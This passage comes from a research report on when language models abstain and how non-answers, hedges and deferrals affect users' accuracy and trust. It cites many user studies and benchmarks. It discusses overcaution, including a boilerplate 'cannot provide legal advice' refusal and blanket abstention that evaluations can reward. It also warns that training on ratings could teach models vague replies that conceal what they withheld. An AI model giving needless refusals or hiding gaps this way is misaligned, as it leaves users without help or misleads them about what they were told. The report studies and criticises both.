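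Abstention was already at 93%, so the higher thresholds had little room to raise it. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Alternatively, the small models may have rated nearly all their answers as less than 50% likely to be right, in which case they should have declined at every threshold. That would mean they were badly underconfident, because when Moon instead applied a 50% threshold outside the models, using their adjusted confidence scores, they answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

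In a further experiment, models did not have to estimate their own confidence. Moon showed each model a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the threshold. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two models with 14 billion parameters did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely responded to the threshold when answering on their own.

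The largest models Moon tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but they scored below zero at the higher penalties. No one has yet shown that a model can reliably adjust its abstention to a penalty stated in the prompt. None of these studies covers the newest models on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard.

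### Prompt wording and grading errors

Other changes to the prompt mattered more than the threshold too. With the threshold at 75%, Moon's models abstained on 35% of questions with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. They abstained on 55% when the prompt allowed abstention without stating a threshold. After Moon fine-tuned one model to abstain according to the stated threshold, it answered only 1% of questions at 75%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%, so a developer who tested only the original prompt would have thought the model extremely cautious.

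Leading models are also sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) made some questions about images unanswerable, for example by covering the relevant part of the picture. It compared a standard prompt, which left the model free to abstain, with one that warned of consequences for wrong answers.

| Model and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
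|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard | 4.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5, warning | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 1.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 41.7% | 59.7% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the warning increased correct abstention by 40 points with almost no downside, so the model already had an ability that it wasn't using under the standard prompt. Adding a second copy of the model to check the first one's answers raised correct abstention to 82.9% with the standard prompt, which would look like a great improvement if abstention recall were the only measure. But the system then answered only 38.2% of the answerable questions correctly.

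Grading errors can have a similar effect. The grader in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it misjudged answers and abstentions at the same rate, it would count about 29 abstentions instead of 30 on the 50 unanswerable questions in the example above. On the 200 answerable questions, it would count about 54 instead of 40, because there are many more answers to mistake for abstentions. Recall would hardly change, but the model would seem to decline 27% of answerable questions instead of 20%.

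Graders can also disagree about what counts as an abstention, for example when a reply rambles through several possibilities without settling on one. For one of Moon's reasoning models, a language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. In a human check of 240 replies, the language model was right 97.1% of the time and the program 83.8%. Checking a few hundred replies this way takes little effort and helps a tester judge whether the other figures are reliable.

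Evaluators can guard against rewarding blanket abstention by including an imaginary model that declines every question. It would have perfect recall and a hallucination rate of zero, but also zero coverage and 100% over-abstention. At the 75% threshold without the "I abstain" line, all 12 of Moon's models scored worse than this imaginary model, including some that abstained on only about 5% of questions. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether it responds to the threshold, and which questions it answers, since a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

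### What drives abstention inside the model

A model may abstain because it is unsure or because the question resembles ones it has learned to decline, and its behavior alone can't show which. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues investigated this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA. They first made GPT-4o answer every question and recorded the probability it gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain.

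GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Three other models showed similar patterns.

Using confidence didn't make GPT-4o good at choosing which questions to decline. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. The prompt may partly explain this, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

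To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions where it only slightly preferred an answer. Adding this difference to the model's activations on new questions made it act more confident, and subtracting the difference made it act less confident. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the least confident setting and 7.0% at the most confident. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, a small drop given how many more it answered.

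The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split is open to question because their measure of confidence includes the probability of choosing the abstention option, which is nearly the behavior they want to explain. The experiment is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that this is purely a belief about whether its answer is right.

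Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but followed the rule loosely. With a threshold of about 46% and confidence of 80%, it abstained about half the time, when it should always have answered. The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A model can evidently use its confidence to decide whether to abstain without accurately comparing that confidence with a threshold in the prompt.

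Itai and colleagues looked for activation patterns linked to three reasons for declining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and possible harm. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differed as little as possible. One question about missing knowledge asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its partner asks who wrote an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the difference in activations across 64 pairs for each reason to get its "abstention direction".

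In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, adding a direction at some of the middle layers made the model decline more ambiguous and unknown questions, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. The model already refused every harmful request, so adding a direction could not increase those refusals. Random directions had no effect. A direction found for one reason for abstaining also affected abstention for the other two, so the three share a component, which fits the overlap between safety refusals and abstention that Son and colleagues found. But adding a direction also made the model decline more answerable questions, so a developer who used this method would still need a way to tell which questions the model should decline.

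## Wording a non-answer and what users make of it

Someone who doesn't know an answer may decline to give one, but a chatbot's guess gives them something to write down. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how often people still decline to answer when they can see such a guess. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they didn't know. Some could also see advice from an AI model. The researchers had picked questions that the model almost always got wrong.

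In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", which is an error penalty λ of 1. The table shows the share of questions that people did not answer.

| Experiment | No pay, no AI | No pay, AI | Pay, no AI | Pay, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI replies, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
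| Same, plus confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Same, with payment reminders instead of ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| AI replies shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Paying people for accuracy made them ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but it did little to restore how often they answered "I don't know". In the experiment with payment reminders, paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and lost about 36 cents.

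Unpaid participants with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers as well as some non-answers. It also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 76 out of 100 with AI advice and 30 without it.

A model that is usually right might have a different effect, and no participant saw the AI admit that it didn't know. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) did compare a guess with a non-answer, on a simpler task. Its 108 participants read shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from a simulated system. The system always labeled the 20 clear descriptions correctly. Another ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".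 On these, one group saw right suggestions, one saw wrong suggestions and one saw the system abstain.

Participants labeled 76% of the ambiguous descriptions correctly after right suggestions, 69% after abstentions and 42% after wrong suggestions. Compared with an abstention, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 27. The earlier formula for the error penalty gives λ = 27/7, or about 4, so the system should make a suggestion only if it is at least 79% likely to be right. This estimate is rough because the 7-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

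Abstaining didn't noticeably lower participants' ratings of the system. On seven-point scales, the abstaining system scored 5.58 for competence and 5.72 for trustworthiness, compared with 5.75 and 5.78 for the one that was always right. But the system that got every ambiguous description wrong scored 5.75 and 5.88. Participants never learned which labels were right, so they had little basis for telling the three systems apart. The result suggests that people will tolerate abstentions on a third of items in one short session, at least if told to expect them. It doesn't show that they value the abstentions, and with about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust.

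### Doubt attached to an answer

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedged replies by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One group saw plain answers. In the other two, half the answers began by expressing uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

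| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Right, all questions | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | 64.7% |

(The last group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% is how often people reached the same answer on their own.)

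First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in the AI and their agreement with it, and raised their accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them statistically significant. The two wordings didn't differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the results don't establish that first-person doubt works better.

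An exploratory breakdown of the AI's wrong answers suggests the two wordings may work differently. When the AI expressed doubt about a wrong answer, people answered correctly 52% of the time with the first-person wording and 48% with the impersonal one. When it expressed no doubt, the figures were 44% and 33%, and the group that saw only plain answers also scored 33%. First-person doubt seems to have made people warier of the whole system, including answers given without doubt, while impersonal doubt mostly affected the answers it was attached to. General wariness helped here because half the answers were wrong. With a more reliable system, it could lead people to reject correct answers.

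Consistent with this reading, people's desire to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it expressed doubt in the first person, but not when it expressed doubt impersonally. Their belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed with either wording.

Kim and colleagues placed expressions of doubt at random, so an answer that expressed doubt was no more likely to be wrong than any other. A model with good confidence estimates would express doubt mostly in wrong answers, which should help users more.

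The people without AI did best overall. Nearly all of them searched the web, and they got 65% right on the questions where the AI was wrong, compared with 52% for people who saw a wrong answer with first-person doubt. On the questions the AI got right, they scored 78%, compared with 88.5% for people who saw plain answers. If the AI had answered only the questions it got right and people had searched for the rest, these figures suggest an overall accuracy of about 77%, above the 64% with plain answers. But this assumes people who get a non-answer behave like people who never had an AI.

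### What to show when a model defers

Two experiments have tested that assumption for systems that *defer*, meaning that they abstain and hand the decision to a person. In the first, by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 198 people looked at photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and judged whether there was an animal in them. All 80 photos were ones on which an AI model had been too unsure to decide, and the researchers chose them so that its guesses were right exactly half the time. The message beside each photo could mention the deferral, the model's guess, both or neither. The table gives the participants' accuracy. (The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages in the paper.)

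| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Simply learning that the model had deferred made people more accurate. Bondi and colleagues think people concentrated harder because the message marked a photo as difficult, though the study didn't measure effort.

Seeing the model's guess made people less accurate, even though the guess was right half the time. Without a message about deferral, a right guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People tended to struggle with the same photos as the model, so they were often unsure, and easy to sway, when its guess was wrong. If the same holds for chatbots, "I don't know" would serve users better than "I don't know, but my guess is…" when the guess is right no more than half the time. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact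 results would carry over to other data or uses.

The second experiment found a drawback to deferring. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these or none of them. After three cases without AI, the clinicians saw six in which an AI scored the likelihood of each condition. One group saw every score. For the other, the message "the model defers to you" replaced all the wrong scores and a few right ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold a score.

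| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI result for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially when they could see scores for the other two conditions. The extra missed treatments occurred even though every clinician in that group had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but this comparison was exploratory. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the rise.

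A chatbot runs a similar risk when it answers only part of a question. If it discusses two possible causes of a symptom and leaves out a third because it is unsure, the user may conclude that the third is unlikely. A partial answer should therefore name what it leaves out and make clear that leaving it out does not rule it out.

### Choosing the words

Consider again the tenant who wants to know how long they have to appeal against an eviction. If the model doesn't know the deadline and can't look it up, it has several options:

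| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare statement | "I don't know the deadline." |
| Reason | "I don't know the deadline, because it depends on local rules that I can't check." |
| Partial answer | "I don't know the exact deadline, but it can be only a few days." |
| Stated confidence | "I'm about 40% sure that it's ten days." |
| Referral to a source | "I don't know the deadline, but the court that issued the order can tell you." |

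The most detailed comparison of such wordings concerns safety refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 replies to requests such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. The researchers gave participants either a harmless or a harmful motive for each request. The table shows how far each kind of refusal scored below a full answer on seven-point scales.

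| Kind of refusal | Satisfaction | Openness about what the model withheld | Willingness to use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.98 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | −2.19 |
| Refusal with an offer of related help | −2.74 | −1.77 | −2.25 |
| Vague reply | −1.41 | −0.94 | −1.21 |

A bare refusal did worst on every measure. A bare "I don't know" might not do as badly, since it doesn't imply that the user has asked for something improper. In the Serengeti experiment, a bare notice of deferral produced the most accurate judgments, although Bondi and colleagues didn't test a notice that gave a reason.

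Giving a reason improved the refusals, mainly by making the model seem more open, but those reasons were for withholding something harmful. Explaining why the model doesn't know something can be more useful, because it may tell the user what to do next, such as supply a missing detail or look for a more recent source. None of the experiments described here compared different explanations for missing knowledge, and their effect may also depend on how often the model abstains.

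People disliked the vague reply least, but it is a poor example of how to abstain. Zheng and colleagues call it "partial compliance" and define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't disclose the refusal. A tenant who got a few general paragraphs about appeals might not notice that the deadline was missing. If developers trained a model on ratings like these, it could learn to give vague replies that hide gaps in its knowledge.

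A model can offer related help while being honest about what it can't provide. According to *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), people in Wester and colleagues' studies of denials were less frustrated and more satisfied when the model said it couldn't give specifics on one topic but could discuss another than when it simply said it couldn't help. Some of those denials concerned technical limits, which are closer to missing knowledge than safety rules are, but being unable to do a task is still different from not knowing a fact.

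Do and Geyer tested partial answers that leave out doubtful facts. They showed 148 IBM employees biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Each participant saw one of five versions. For the question in the fourth column, participants judged whether a statement related to the biography was correct, and they could check Wikipedia.

| Version | Example | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
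|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | "…before moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% |
| False facts highlighted | Same text, false part in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| True facts highlighted | Same text, true part in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| False facts removed | "[..]" | 3.87 | 86% |
| False facts made vague | "…before moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% |

People trusted the text significantly more when the false facts were removed or made vague than they trusted the other three versions. They also judged statements more accurately with these versions than when the false facts were highlighted, but not significantly more accurately than with the unchanged text. They didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, perhaps because hardly anyone had heard of the people in them.

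These are the best results here for partial answers, but human checkers had labeled every fact in advance, so the system never made a mistake about which facts were false. A real model would remove some true facts and keep some false ones. The edited texts were also more accurate than the others, which alone could explain the higher trust. Removing a fact has an advantage over making it vague, because the "[..]" shows readers that something is missing. The vague version reads smoothly, so a reader who needs the exact year may not realize that the model had one and withheld it.

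There is less evidence on stating confidence as a percentage. Kim and colleagues tested only doubt expressed in words. They cite an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues in which showing a system's numerical confidence improved people's performance, but they also note that people, even experts, often misread such numbers. A tenant given an answer of ten days marked "40% sure" may remember the ten days and forget the 40%. No experiment described here compared such a reply with a plain "I don't know".

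None of these studies tested whether naming a source helps. Kim and colleagues put links in every AI answer, and Do and Geyer put one under every biography. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person, compared with 23% of the answers without doubt in the same group. They were no more likely to report reading the links. Do and Geyer found no significant difference in link use between their five versions. Doubt may prompt some people to check, but a link that is always there seems to do little to direct them. The people who searched without AI did well, which is a reason to try a more specific referral.

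### A non-answer rewritten

Here is a poor reply to the tenant:

> I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot provide legal advice. Please consult a qualified professional.

It reads like a safety refusal, although the real problem is a missing fact. The tenant might try to get around the supposed rule by rewording the question, or might put off finding a lawyer without realizing that the deadline could be days away. A better version would be:

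> I don't know the deadline for your appeal. It depends on where you live and what kind of order you received, and it can be only a few days, so I'd check today. Your court papers may list a date, or you can call the court that issued them and ask. I can help you write the appeal in the meantime.

The first sentence names the missing fact so that the tenant won't mistake its omission for an answer. The wording is "I don't know" rather than "It's unclear" because the court does know. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 21% of the people who saw first-person doubt attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal doubt. The reply gives no best guess at the number of days because wrong guesses swayed people too easily in the film and Serengeti experiments. It does include the one general fact that makes the matter urgent. The offer at the end follows the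 style that did well in Wester and colleagues' study.

Nobody has tested this combination, and parts of it could work against each other. The offer to help with the appeal, for instance, might keep the tenant in the chat when they should be calling the court. A developer could test that by giving some users the reply without its last sentence and comparing how many in each group find the right deadline.

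## How trust changes as users see answers succeed and fail

People who use a chatbot for months judge it partly by what happens when they follow its answers. To do this they need *outcome feedback*, which is information about whether an answer was right. They get it when a program crashes or an exam is marked, for example. The participants who labeled shoppers' descriptions in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment received no such feedback.

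### Sixty bets on a simulated system

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to follow trust from one answer to the next. Each participant played 60 rounds with a simulated question-answering system. A round had three steps:

1. The participant saw a question, the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage.
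2. The participant decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10¢ on that decision.
3. The game revealed whether the answer was right and paid out or took the bet.

The researchers first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers then switched to invented questions with no real answers, so participants had to rely mainly on the stated confidence.

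In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time. It showed 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so people could learn to judge its answers by its confidence. Two other groups saw the same behavior except in rounds 11 to 15 of 60. In those rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence, and the other saw five right answers with 10–40% confidence.

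Bets averaged 7¢ in the control group and 5¢ after the confident errors. People also became worse at judging whether an answer was right, with 78% of their decisions correct compared with 89% in the control group. Underconfident right answers lowered bets much less but reduced participants' winnings nearly as much. The average gain per round was 5.2¢ in the control group, 4.2¢ after the underconfident answers and 4.0¢ after the confident errors.

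Further groups saw between one and nine confident errors. The table counts winnings from round 19 onward, when the errors were over for everyone.

| Confident errors | Total won | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Right decisions up to round 40 | Right decisions after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207¢ | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 188¢ | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
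| 3 | 193¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 158¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 147¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 118¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error lowered bets by about 0.5¢, which could have been chance. With 27 to 39 people in each group, small differences between groups mean little, such as the group with three errors winning more than the group with one. The loss after five or more errors is clearer. By the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five confident errors had relearned to judge the answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet 1.5¢ less. Some of that caution was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the problem had ended.

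The damage to trust also spread from one topic to another. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of them, bets fell by 0.94¢ in the affected topic and 0.53¢ in the other. If chatbot users react the same way, a model's bad guesses about law could make them trust its arithmetic less, and declining the legal questions might prevent that.

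The experiment can't confirm this, because the system never abstained. The closest case to a needless abstention was a right answer given with low confidence, but participants then learned that the answer was right, whereas someone who gets an "I don't know" sees no answer to check. A bet is also an imperfect measure of trust in the system, because a participant who was sure an answer was wrong could bet the full 10¢ against it.

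People can quickly correct for a system's bias if the bias stays the same. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge 50 answers from a simulated AI by its stated confidence, with feedback after each one. With an overconfident AI, the share of correct judgments rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence wasn't shifted. Learning was harder when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the people in that group never learned the pattern. The researchers had made right and wrong answers easy to separate by confidence, so learning would probably be slower with a real chatbot.

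### When the error comes and how serious it is

Some errors matter more than others, but in a bet they all count the same. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Most groups saw one false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless. The error was either serious or minor, and came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no errors.

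Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error did. The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other weakened when the researchers left out the groups without errors (p = 0.08).

People gave only one rating, right after the final image, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a late error lasts. It does suggest that if trust is measured only at the end of a session, two systems with the same number of errors could get different ratings because their errors came in a different order.

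### How earlier replies change the meaning of later ones

Users also learn how a system words its answers. In *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw a geography question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…", but not the answer. They could rely on the agent and win or lose points, or choose to look up the answer later and score zero.

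People seem to give more weight to a phrase like "I'm pretty sure" when it comes from an agent that often expresses doubt. Two agents used the same moderately confident phrases, but one otherwise sounded certain and the other sounded doubtful. People relied on these phrases 57% of the time when they came from the usually doubtful agent and 52% of the time when they came from the usually certain one.

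Participants rated the agent that expressed doubt as less competent than the confident agent (2.45 versus 3.35 out of 5), and fewer were willing to work with it again (40% versus 74%). A developer who looked only at calibration would miss both effects. Zhou and colleagues tested doubtful phrases rather than non-answers, so the effects may not be the same size for abstention.

### Confidence labels before and after the truth comes out

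*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for a chatbot to display its confidence separately from its wording, using 5,151 American users of generative AI. Each person saw one exchange, in which a chatbot answered a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, another indicator or none. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, then rated their trust again.

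Before people learned whether an answer was right, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. The type of indicator had a small effect on trust at that point, but no detectable effect once people knew whether the answer was right. Correctness then accounted for nearly half of the variation in trust. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

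Confidence indicators can still be useful despite this result. They are meant to help users judge answers they don't yet know to be right or wrong, so they serve no purpose once the user knows. A single exchange is also too little for users to learn whether high confidence usually comes with a right answer. The experiment does show that a known outcome matters much more than a label, at least when people rate the chatbot moments after learning the outcome.

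### Adapting to the user's current trust

Trust built up over earlier answers affects how carefully people consider the next one. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants worked through 30 problems with advice from an AI. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

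When the doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% if it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the advice to the latest trust rating. Below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. Above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group, this changed the results for science questions as follows:

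| When the user and the model disagreed | Same advice for everyone | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions right at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

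An abstaining model could use the same idea by stating its doubts more forcefully to users who trust it too much, though these experiments didn't test this. But a chatbot has no direct measure of how much its user trusts it. The researchers' best estimate of trust, based on the record of past answers, had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. They also acknowledge that in most real settings, neither the user nor the AI gets prompt feedback on which decisions were right.

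### How many answers a user needs to check

To judge whether abstention has made a system more reliable, a user can check a series of its answers and see whether the share that are right is closer to the accuracy expected with abstention or without it. In the 100-question example, a model that answers everything is right 74.5% of the time, while one that answers only the 50 questions it is surest of is right 95% of the time.

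Each right answer multiplies the odds in favor of 95% by 0.95/0.745, or about 1.28. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.255, or about 0.20. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the user starts with even odds and finds $r$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones, the log of the odds is

$$r\ln\frac{0.95}{0.745} + w\ln\frac{0.05}{0.255} = 0.243\,r - 1.629\,w.$$

If the true rate is 95%, each checked answer adds an average of

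$$0.95 \times 0.243 - 0.05 \times 1.629 \approx 0.149.$$

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of $\ln 20$, or about 3.00, so the user needs about 3.00/0.149, or 20, checked answers on average.

The number of answers a user needs depends heavily on luck. Thirteen right answers in a row are enough, and about half of users would get such a run at the start. One error raises the total to 21 answers, because it takes nearly seven right answers to offset a wrong one. Even a perfectly rational user should therefore react more strongly to an error than to a success when most answers are right. Users also need fewer answers, on average, to detect the lower rate. If the system is right only 74.5% of the time, the user needs an average of about 13 checked answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the higher rate.

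Few people check every answer. If the user checks one in ten at random, 20 checks take 200 answers. The selective model declines half of the questions, so the user has to ask about 400. A less cautious model, which answers 80 of every 100 questions and gets 85.6% of those right, is much harder to distinguish from one that answers everything:

| Model | Checked answers needed | Answers received if one in ten is checked | Questions asked |
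|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 50 of every 100 | about 20 | about 200 | about 400 |
| Answers 80 of every 100 | about 80 | about 800 | about 1,000 |

At five questions a day, that takes 80 days with the first model and 200 with the second, and the user has to put up with abstentions the whole time.

Real users would probably need longer, because the calculation assumes that they know the two possible accuracy rates, remember every result and pick answers to check at random. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they checked answers sometimes but not always. Common reasons for checking included high stakes and wanting to be sure before sharing the information. Questions that prompt checking for these reasons may be harder than average, which would make the system look worse than it is. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether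 repeated evidence changes the beliefs people report about an AI at all.

### When outcomes stay hidden

Without feedback, people can fail to notice far larger differences than the one between 74.5% and 95%. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. On the first four questions, the model's arguments supported the right answer every time, half the time or never. Checking one answer would be enough to tell a model that was always right from one that was never right.

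When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Reliance generally started high and fell when people saw errors, rather than growing as they saw successes. If that holds for chatbots in general, abstention may do more to preserve users' initial trust than to increase it.

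In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who got no feedback judged a model partly by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. People using that standard would not trust a model more for declining a question, and they would trust it less for correcting a mistake they were confident about.

Feedback doesn't always improve users' decisions either. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people identified cities in photos with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Without feedback, only 26–29% of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI recognized that its confidence was off. In a second experiment, where people got feedback during ten practice rounds and a message explaining how the AI's confidence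 was off, 74–76% recognized it. But people warned about an overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Abstention can therefore build trust through experience only when users find out which answers were right. A programmer who runs a model's code may find out in an afternoon whether 20 answers worked. A tenant who asks about an eviction deadline may learn the outcome of a single answer, after it is too late to appeal. For questions like the tenant's, the service's operator could check a random sample of answers and publish the results, along with the share of abstentions that were justified. The same checks would serve every user, but users would have to trust the operator's figures instead of their own experience.

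## What repeated non-answers do to trust and reliance

Most people who use a chatbot have no published error rates to go by, so they judge it by the mix of answers and non-answers they get. Two experiments from the fall of 2026 put people in this position. In the first, Nahar and colleagues had people rate each reply and then the system as a whole. In the second, people made financial decisions, and researchers counted how often they took an AI's advice after it had sometimes stayed silent.

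### Eighteen questions with up to four non-answers

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with a reply to every question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test covering many popular misconceptions, and included whether spicy food causes ulcers and what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false reply to each question in advance, both two sentences long. One false reply was that American lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps their client's case.

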